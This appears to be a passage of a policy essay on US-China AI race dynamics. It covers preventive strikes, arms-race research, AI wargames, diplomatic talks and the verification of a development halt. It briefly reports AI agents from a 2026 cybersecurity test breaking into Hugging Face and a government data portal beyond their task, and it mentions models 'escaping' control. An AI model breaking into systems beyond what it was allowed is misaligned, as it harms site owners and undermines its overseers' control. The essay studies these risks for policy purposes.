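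American planners doubted that an atomic attack would defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic bombing of 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Red Army from advancing rapidly into Western Europe.

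The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American analysts had expected. The test did not end the debate over preventive war, because the Soviet arsenal would stay small for several years. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. Days later Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to, and the air force suspended him.

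President Truman's advisers considered preventive war in NSC-68, their April 1950 strategy paper, and rejected it. They thought that a surprise attack probably wouldn't force a surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun much of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find the attack morally repugnant. Dwight Eisenhower raised the idea again in private during his first year as president, but by early 1955 his government had formally ruled it out. The balance of power shifted much as the advocates of preventive war had feared, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war against each other.

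Washington did not strike, although it took the danger very seriously. In the strike inequality, the harm it hoped to avoid was large, but the chance of success was low and the war would have been enormous.

China looked like an easier target in 1963, because it had no bomb and only a few known nuclear sites. President Kennedy expected a Chinese bomb to be among the worst events of the decade, and feared it would help Beijing dominate South-East Asia. In July he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied a blockade, sabotage by agents from Taiwan, and air strikes with conventional or nuclear weapons.

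Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued for leaving the programme alone. He expected China to have a small, vulnerable arsenal that it would hesitate to use, so the bomb would change the military balance much less than Kennedy feared. An attack might miss sites that American intelligence hadn't found, and China could rebuild the others. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see a Chinese test than start an unprovoked attack. They would still consider striking the sites if war with China broke out for some other reason.

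China tested its bomb on 16 October. The device used uranium, whereas American analysts had expected plutonium, so the officials who had considered bombing the programme had misunderstood an important part of it. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had also debated an attack. During border fighting in 1969, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union didn't attack either.

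This case does not fit the prediction that a state will strike a rival's decisive weapon, but that is partly because American officials came to think China's bomb would not be decisive. They might have decided differently if they had shared Kennedy's estimate of the danger.

### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

Israel faced a smaller enemy in 1981 and thought it had more to lose. France was building the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, and Israeli leaders feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs, a handful of which could have devastated a country the size of Israel. Israel first pressed France to drop the project. Many people also suspect Israeli agents of blowing up reactor parts in France in 1979 and, in 1980, of killing an Egyptian scientist who worked for Iraq.

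Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government decided to strike Iraq's reactor before it started up, because bombing a working reactor could spread radiation over Baghdad. Israeli jets destroyed it on 7 June 1981. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate.

Later evidence casts doubt on the once widespread view that Osirak was the model of a successful preventive strike. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, particularly with inspectors and French engineers on site. She concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without firmly deciding to make one, and that the attack persuaded Saddam to start a secret weapons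 programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was easier to hide, and the programme's staff grew from several hundred to several thousand. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War discovered far more than Western intelligence had known about.

The case for the strike had critics before then. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, cite Dan Reiter, who put "success" in quotation marks in the title of his article on the raid, and Richard Betts, who called his *The Osirak Fallacy*. The Gulf War and the inspections stopped Iraq's second programme, which weakens a possible defence of the raid, that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

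Iran's programme was larger, better protected and much closer to a weapon. By June 2025 the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. A 2015 agreement had limited the programme until the United States withdrew in 2018. Sabotage had also slowed it, most famously the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged about a thousand centrifuges and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel.

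Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. Israeli leaders said that Iran was close to a weapon, although American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that it wasn't building one. The timing was also favourable, because Israel had recently weakened Iran's air defences and its allies in Lebanon. On 22 June the United States bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain, and struck a nuclear complex at Isfahan.

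An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. After the strikes damaged its known sites, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July, and they could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, a few at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire began on 24 June and lasted eight months. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and their stated reasons again included the nuclear programme. In the war that followed, Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres knocked some American military capabilities offline, according to TechRadar.

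The cases of Iraq and Iran suggest that the worked example overstated the benefit of attacking, because it usually assumed that a successful strike ends the race for good. If a strike instead delays the rival by a year or two and leads the rival to continue in secret, the attacker soon faces the same decision with worse intelligence, and may have to fight again.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

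Four cases can't show how governments usually behave. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear infrastructure in a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests showed that a state was more likely to strike, or seriously consider it, if the two countries had already fought each other, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

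The coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If the model is a logit, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, a history of violent conflict multiplies the odds by about 17. The 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from about 2 to 120, so the direction of the association is much clearer than its size. Another team reproduced the coefficient in 2020 from the original data and code. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test whether other reasonable models would give the same result.

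Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were willing to face serious consequences if they thought the rival's bomb would be a major threat to them. This supports the argument that fear of a future shift in power can outweigh fear of war.

But the study's data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter was conventional. The study also counts attacks and serious consideration of attacks as the same outcome, so Washington's debate over striking China, which ended in restraint, is grouped with the bombing of Osirak. The results are therefore better evidence about when leaders consider a strike than about what makes them carry one out.

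Actual attacks on nuclear programmes are uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Several occurred during wars that had begun for other reasons, including the Allied attacks on heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s.

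### Arms races and war

Other research examines whether countries that race to arm are more likely to fight. In a famous early study, published in 1979, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and classified 28 of them as following an arms race. Twenty-three of those 28 disputes became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Much of this gap came from how Wallace counted wars. He split the world wars into many pairs of countries and treated each pair as a separate war. In 1983, Paul Diehl reworked the analysis with a different measure of arms races and fewer duplicate cases. He found that a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with about one in seven of the others. Most of the wars in his sample began without a build-up.

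Both men started from disputes that had already broken out, so neither counted races that ended peacefully. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) corrected this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*. They studied pairs of governments that regarded each other as rivals between 1816 and 1993, and counted an arms race whenever both sides' military spending or personnel showed sustained, rapid growth, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into military disputes and to go to war.

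This is better evidence than Wallace's, but it doesn't show that races cause wars. Governments arm when they expect to fight, so an approaching war can cause a race. Deep hostility can also cause both. If very hostile rivals race more often and fight more often than others, wars would be more common among rivals that race, even if racing had no effect on the chance of war.

| Relationship | Pairs that race | Wars | Pairs that do not race | Wars |
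|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hostile, 40% chance of war | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Less hostile, 5% chance of war | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 100 | 12 |

In this example, pairs that race go to war almost three times as often as pairs that don't, even though stopping a race would not prevent any wars. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces the problem but does not remove it, because some rivalries are much more bitter than others and researchers can measure bitterness only roughly.

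An arms race in these studies also means more soldiers and more military spending. Extra tanks usually shift the military balance a little each year, whereas the argument for a first strike on AI depends on one sudden shift. So the studies can't settle whether an AI race would lead to war.

### Simulated AI races

Some researchers have tried to study the AI race more directly by asking people to act it out. In the game Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. The teams divide their research effort between capabilities and safety, and take up to two policy actions, which they may keep secret. They can invent almost any action, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

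*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses, and at least 39 games included people working in or training for AI or AI governance. Five games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Most of the in-person games were in Britain, and the players were mainly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans.

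Sabotage and theft were routine, and the facilitators list the theft of AI models or research secrets among the most common events in all the games. Attacks to stop the leader were less common, though the side in second place launched one "in quite a few games". The facilitators' example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet's project. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force against Taiwan mainly to get control of chip production. A few games reached nuclear war. The facilitators give no overall count of attacks, and they completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so their account relies heavily on memory.

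The attacks tended to come near the end, when one side was about to deploy its most advanced system. Players who were behind felt justified in attacking because they had no assurance that their country would stay independent afterwards. They seem to have discovered this commitment problem without anyone explaining the theory. The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. They also came to think that a good outcome often requires the countries to agree beforehand that each will keep its own system of government, whoever wins.

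The rules encouraged some of this behaviour. Cyber power and military power count towards winning, so a team has reason to accumulate both. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. A game lasts about four and a half hours on average, so players near the end have little future play to protect. Under the RAND model of repeated play, players in that position would show less restraint whatever the technology. The three facilitators also designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

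TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* gives a journalist's firsthand account of these assumptions at work in a game in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. No team spent anything on safety that turn. In the end, one team deployed a system it wasn't sure was safe, and the system wiped out humanity. The article notes that the rules already assume that powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous. Gruetzemacher said he wanted players to leave with a visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong, which is a different aim from forecasting.

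In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced system a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many of the players knew the risks well. This result is harder to attribute to the rules than the others are. The players were trying to win a game and no lives were at stake, but people who work on AI safety might have been expected to hesitate at least once.

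RAND's exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. Rich Girven, who works on them, reports 52 runs of nine different crises in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play summed across participants. Each run lasts two hours, which implies an average of about 13 people per run. They play American officials advising the president, and nobody plays a Chinese government with choices of its own.

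*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for government help. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had the same scenario and intelligence, so their disagreement came from what they already believed about the value of reaching AGI first.

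Players went further in Cyber Surprise, another RAND scenario. In it, China has a new AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and American spies are rapidly losing their access to Chinese networks. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025, some with former senior national-security officials. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. They proposed this even though they had little reliable information about what the system could do and couldn't be sure that China was behind the scenario's cyberattacks on American companies.

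The scenario encourages that response, because it gives the players an advantage that shrinks by the day. Other exercises script the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on seven Societal Warfare games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, describes a storyline in which China runs a disinformation campaign and then physically attacks American AI infrastructure. Those games can show how Americans might respond to such an attack, but they provide no evidence that China would make one.

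RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study when the United States or China would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI programme, and how beliefs about the timing of AGI affect that choice. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

Governments have run exercises too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process in 2022 in which officials took the roles of the United States and China to see how the race might unfold. The details are classified. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came from a day-long exercise that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and its findings are preliminary.

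CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two US House committees took part. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played Beijing. It attacked ports and logistics software to slow an American response to a crisis over Taiwan, and its first move disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. The exercise concerned a war over territory, so it provides little evidence about whether China would attack to stop AGI. Using such an agent could avoid relying on Western players to guess how Beijing would behave, although one trained on past operations may be a poor guide to a decision that no Chinese government has faced.

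### What carries over to AI

The most important difference from the strikes on Osirak in Iraq and Fordow in Iran is that the United States and China could both answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Of the historical cases, the closest to a strike on China today is the one Moscow considered in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons but far fewer than it has now. In all four cases, the power considering an attack was also stronger than its target, or at least had more nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that struck American data centres because it was losing the race would be attacking from the weaker position.

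American restraint in 1949 and 1964 is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet and Chinese bombs threatened to let each country deter the United States, not disarm it. A government that believed a rival's superintelligence would soon leave it defenceless would have more to fear than Truman or Johnson did, and might accept a risk of nuclear war that they refused.

AI programmes are also harder targets than nuclear programmes. Osirak was one building, and Iran's enrichment depended on a few large plants. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, describes Chinese AI as a crowded commercial market in which firms compete for different customers. ByteDance sells to consumers, Zhipu AI earns most of its revenue from installing systems for businesses, and Alibaba gives its models away to attract cloud customers. Bombing these firms' data centres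 would destroy ordinary services along with any attempt to build superintelligence, and other firms might continue the work.

If no single threshold in AI is decisive, as the article also argues, leaders would have no obvious moment to attack. A bomb programme has visible milestones, such as starting a reactor or testing a device, and Begin's government timed its attack by one of them. Even so, American analysts were wrong about China's bomb in 1964, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium in 2025. It would probably be harder still to judge the capability of a rival's secret AI model.

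Poor information can lead to a strike as well as to caution. In 1964 it made an attack on China's programme look less likely to succeed, but the players in RAND's Cyber Surprise wanted to act before they knew what they were facing. When leaders are uncertain, whether they strike or wait may depend on how much time they have. The Johnson administration could study China's programme for months, while the players had two hours. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond, unless a breakthrough took it by surprise.

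Of the tactics used against past weapons programmes, covert sabotage carries over best to AI races. It was common in Intelligence Rising, and many players in Cyber Surprise proposed it. Sabotage also preceded the bombing of Osirak by about two years and that of Natanz by about 15.

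## Whether Washington and Beijing would halt, and could check each other

Both governments are racing, or at least letting their companies race. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, so an observer can't tell from the race alone which game they are in. That depends on whether each government prefers a mutual halt to a mutual race, and whether it would keep building in secret if its rival really stopped.

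Neither government appears to have offered the other a halt that both could check, so nobody has tested whether they would halt or could verify that the other had. The available evidence is what leaders say, what they fund and what they sign. Speeches are the weakest evidence, because a government that expected its rival to race would talk about winning even if it wanted a halt.

### The American position

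The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, described the United States as competing for global dominance in AI. Most of its measures were meant to speed up development, with fewer regulations and quicker permits for data centres. The administration also promised research on controlling AI systems and government testing of advanced models for national-security risks. It planned to manage the danger while moving fast, and made no provision for stopping.

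Trump has been consistent about this since. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that he has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. In late September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that he called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI in general.)

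Taken at face value, this is a deadlock. Trump objects to international rules as such, so he would also object to a halt that bound China equally. A government can reach that position without an extreme view of AI. If it puts the chance of losing control at 1%, mutual racing in the worked example is worth −0.4, and it will refuse a mutual halt if it values the lost progress at more than 0.4. But Trump could also be bargaining, or speaking to voters and investors.

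The administration's main domestic agreement on AI does not legally require any company to slow down. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. China isn't a party, so the accord gives Washington no information about what Beijing is building. It might reassure Beijing a little about American companies, but only if Chinese officials could see the auditors' findings and believed them.

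Washington has put more effort into slowing China. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies had been renting data centres in South-East Asia to train models on chips they couldn't legally buy, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. A few days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the general policy, arguing in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington is acting as though it expects the race to continue and wants to improve its odds.

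### The Chinese position

Chinese leaders regularly talk about keeping AI under human control. It was a theme of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and a national safety framework of September 2025 treats loss of control as a risk. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

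Beijing's international proposals are about cooperation and access. In July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology, but he did not propose a halt. A country that is behind has its own reasons to want AI shared widely. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, sharing the gains makes the trailing side much readier to halt, but it also makes that side better off if nobody halts. So the proposals could come from fear of AI, a wish to catch up, or both.

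China is also still building AI. TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* cites an industry ministry official who said that the country's AI industry has more than 6,600 companies and is worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $180 billion. That figure is the size of an industry, so it can't be compared with what a government or company spends on training models. The article also reports that the ministry plans to support breakthroughs in chips and algorithms and to use a state AI fund to draw in private investment. The official added that more than 30% of large manufacturers now use AI and that Chinese firms had developed over 400 models of humanoid robot.

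Much of this effort goes into using AI in factories, which fits the reports that Beijing sees a gradual contest with no single finish line. If the prize in the worked example is ±3, a mutual halt is stable once the chance of losing control passes about 7%. But a government that expects modest gains from AI may also expect modest dangers and see no reason to halt. Beijing's statements fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma in which it would sign a halt and cheat, and its record so far doesn't settle which.

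### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue it and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

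The channel could help each government explain accidents involving its AI agents before the other mistakes them for attacks. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also broken into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate. If American agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials might think a sabotage campaign had begun. A quick, believable explanation could stop them from responding in kind.

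But Berkowitz points out that the agreement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggests that they start by defining what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. The commentary argues that a spoken promise isn't enough, and that regulators can't learn how the risks develop without a record of cases.

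The leaders met again in Shenzhen before the next round of the dialogue. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

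The understanding has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both militaries honoured the new understanding, it would lower the risk of the "flash war" that Brundage fears. It doesn't address the choice between racing and halting, and Bessent said it has nothing to do with competition.

The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 1 December. By then they were quarrelling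 about the new chip restrictions, which Beijing called economic coercion. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami later in December.

Even a successful round of talks would have fallen far short of a halt. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but this benefit extends only to talks that would not reduce that lead.

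### Pressure from inside the industry

Some people building advanced AI want to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from inside the industry, called for this in July 2026. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, the companies coordinate their pace, and governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

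Others in the industry disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed MAIM, sounded more worried. He wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

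The incidents with AI agents gave these warnings a concrete basis. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Politicians could treat loss of control as theoretical before 2026, but the two governments have now set up a channel partly to deal with it. Chinese commentary on the talks refers to models "escaping".

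The incidents don't measure q, the chance that the winner of a race loses control with catastrophic results. People contained the agents, and the damage was far less than the −40 in the worked example. A government could conclude that developers are losing control of their agents, or that they can catch failures and fix them. Trump's comments in November suggest that the incidents had not changed his mind about the balance of benefits and dangers.

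Companies and states also have different payoffs. A company that falls behind may lose its customers or go bankrupt, while a government may fear for its country's independence. A company can gain from a slower pace if it already has a profitable product and its rivals slow down too. If every American developer asked for a pause, Washington could still refuse to support one, fund the work directly, or hire people who opposed the pause. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop a laboratory in Beijing either.

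Companies do affect the game indirectly. They know more than anyone else about how their systems behave, so a warning from them can raise a government's estimate of q. They could also show that outside inspection of an AI laboratory is possible. The evaluators Amodei wants inside American companies would face many of the same problems as foreign inspectors, with far less at stake if a secret leaked.

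### How sure each side has to be

Suppose both governments came to see the danger as serious, with q at 0.3. The worked example is then a stag hunt, in which Washington loses 7 by halting while Beijing races and 5 by racing when both could have halted. As before, Washington should halt if it is more than 7/12, or about 58%, sure that Beijing has halted.

Verification can raise Washington's confidence above that level. Suppose that before any inspection Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing has stopped. In 100 such cases, Beijing has stopped in 30 and is racing in 70. If inspections would catch a racing programme 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm, they expose 49 of the 70 and miss 21. Beijing has therefore stopped in 30 of the 51 cases that produce a clean report, so a clean report raises Washington's confidence to about 59%, which is just enough.

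A halt requires a high enough chance of detecting violations, and how high depends on how dangerous AI is and how much the two sides trusted each other to begin with.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Confidence needed | Detection needed if trust starts at 10% | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 92% | 69% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | None | None |

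This bears out Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect monitoring may be enough, as long as the danger is well above the level at which a halt first becomes stable. Near that level, monitoring has to be almost perfect.

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone can't sustain an agreement, so inspectors also have to deter cheating. With q at 0.1, racing alone is worth 5 if the rival doesn't notice. If the rival notices and resumes its own programme in time, both return to an even race worth −4. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the chance of discovery exceeds 5/9, about 56%, provided that the rival really would resume racing.

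Both calculations assume that inspectors would discover cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Finding a secret programme a month before it reaches superintelligence would be almost useless to an honest side that needs two years to restart its own. A halt that lets both sides keep their chips and engineers in place would make both restarting and cheating quicker.

False alarms also do damage. If a monthly check wrongly reports cheating 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22% in a year and about 91% in ten years. The two governments would need a way to investigate an alarm before either acted on it, and the new incident channel could perhaps develop into one.

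Each government also needs to be confident that the other would halt. Washington may be sure that Beijing prefers a halt but still expect it to race because Beijing doubts that Washington would stop. Inspecting only China, however thoroughly, would not solve this.

### How one side could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers many kinds of AI agreement, not only a halt. It assumes that states will try to cheat and concludes that many of these agreements look verifiable, although the more demanding ones would take considerable preparation. A complete halt is in some ways the easiest agreement to check, because any large training run breaks it. If the two sides agreed to build slowly instead, inspectors would have to judge whether a permitted project was careful enough.

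Each government can learn something about the other's AI work without its permission, from satellites, spies, defectors, and customs and payment records that show large chip orders. But none of these sources is sure to expose a programme hidden in data centres that the other side already uses for ordinary business.

#### Tracking chips

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. In principle, inspectors could register every chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to its data centre. They could also help verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The Trump administration's Action Plan proposed exploring such location checks to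 keep chips out of rival countries, and the same technology could be used to verify a treaty.

The register would have large gaps. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that before the November restrictions, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. A location check would not flag the rented chips, because they are where the records place them, in Malaysia or elsewhere, while their users are in China. Smuggled chips might not respond to the check at all. Inspectors would therefore need to know who is using each chip as well as where it is.

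The chips China makes for itself are another gap. Bessent says that Chinese companies are ordering few of the American chips they are allowed to buy while they develop their own, and that they are probably many years behind. If he is right, Chinese-made chips add little to a secret programme today. But they could matter a great deal in a halt that lasted decades, so inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese chip factories as well as American and Taiwanese ones.

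#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and examine the connections between them. Training a large model requires very fast links between many chips, whereas running one for customers usually requires less. Inspectors could limit those links, seal equipment and install cameras.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If 1% of the chips at a declared site were doing forbidden work, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. This works only if the operators can't switch tasks when the inspectors arrive, and only at sites the inspectors know about.

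#### Checking workloads

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a full account of the data and method it claims to have used. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training on their own machines and compare the results with the saved records. To disguise a forbidden run as something harmless, a developer would have to invent a false training history that produced the same records. Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips to measure the traffic, which would not require trusting the chips.

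These checks are best at finding one enormous training run. A country that cheated could divide the work between sites, or make progress through small experiments that fall below any limit. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips it needed to hide. Suppose that building superintelligence today would take all of a country's chips, and that researchers halve the requirement every year. After four years, it would take only about 6% of those chips, so a hidden stock of 7% would be enough. A halt that also covered algorithms would slow this research, but satellites can't detect it, and a few people can test an idea on a small computer.

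#### Combining the methods

Since every method has gaps, an agreement would probably use several. In a study of rules for large-scale AI, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checks. One is security features built into the chips, two are separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the devices don't exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker.

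Several mediocre checks can add up to a good one. Three methods that each miss 40% of violations would together miss about 6% if their failures were independent, which is low enough for a halt at q = 0.3 even if trust starts at only 10%. But a secret site full of unregistered chips would defeat chip tracking, sampling and workload checks together, leaving detection to spies, satellites and whistleblowers.

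### What inspection gives away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security, and that often no arrangement does both. They found this problem in the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

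AI inspections could expose two kinds of information. The first is commercial and technical secrets. An inspector who can repeat a training run has seen the data and method, and perhaps the model itself. The leading country has more to lose from this than the trailing one. If a leak closed the gap between them, the leader would also lose much of its reason to feel safe in a halt.

The other is a list of targets. In the earlier example of a side with a 20% chance of winning, a strike that ended the race was worth up to 16.2 at q = 0.3. If the strike had a 10% chance of success, that side would attack only if it expected the war to cause harm of less than 1.6. If the inspectors' maps of buildings, power lines and cooling systems raised the chance of success to 40%, the limit would rise to about 6.5. The maps are harmless while the halt lasts, but the side that has them would keep them if it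 collapsed. The leader might respond by hiding or hardening its data centres, as Mazarr recommends for other reasons, which would make the next inspection more difficult.

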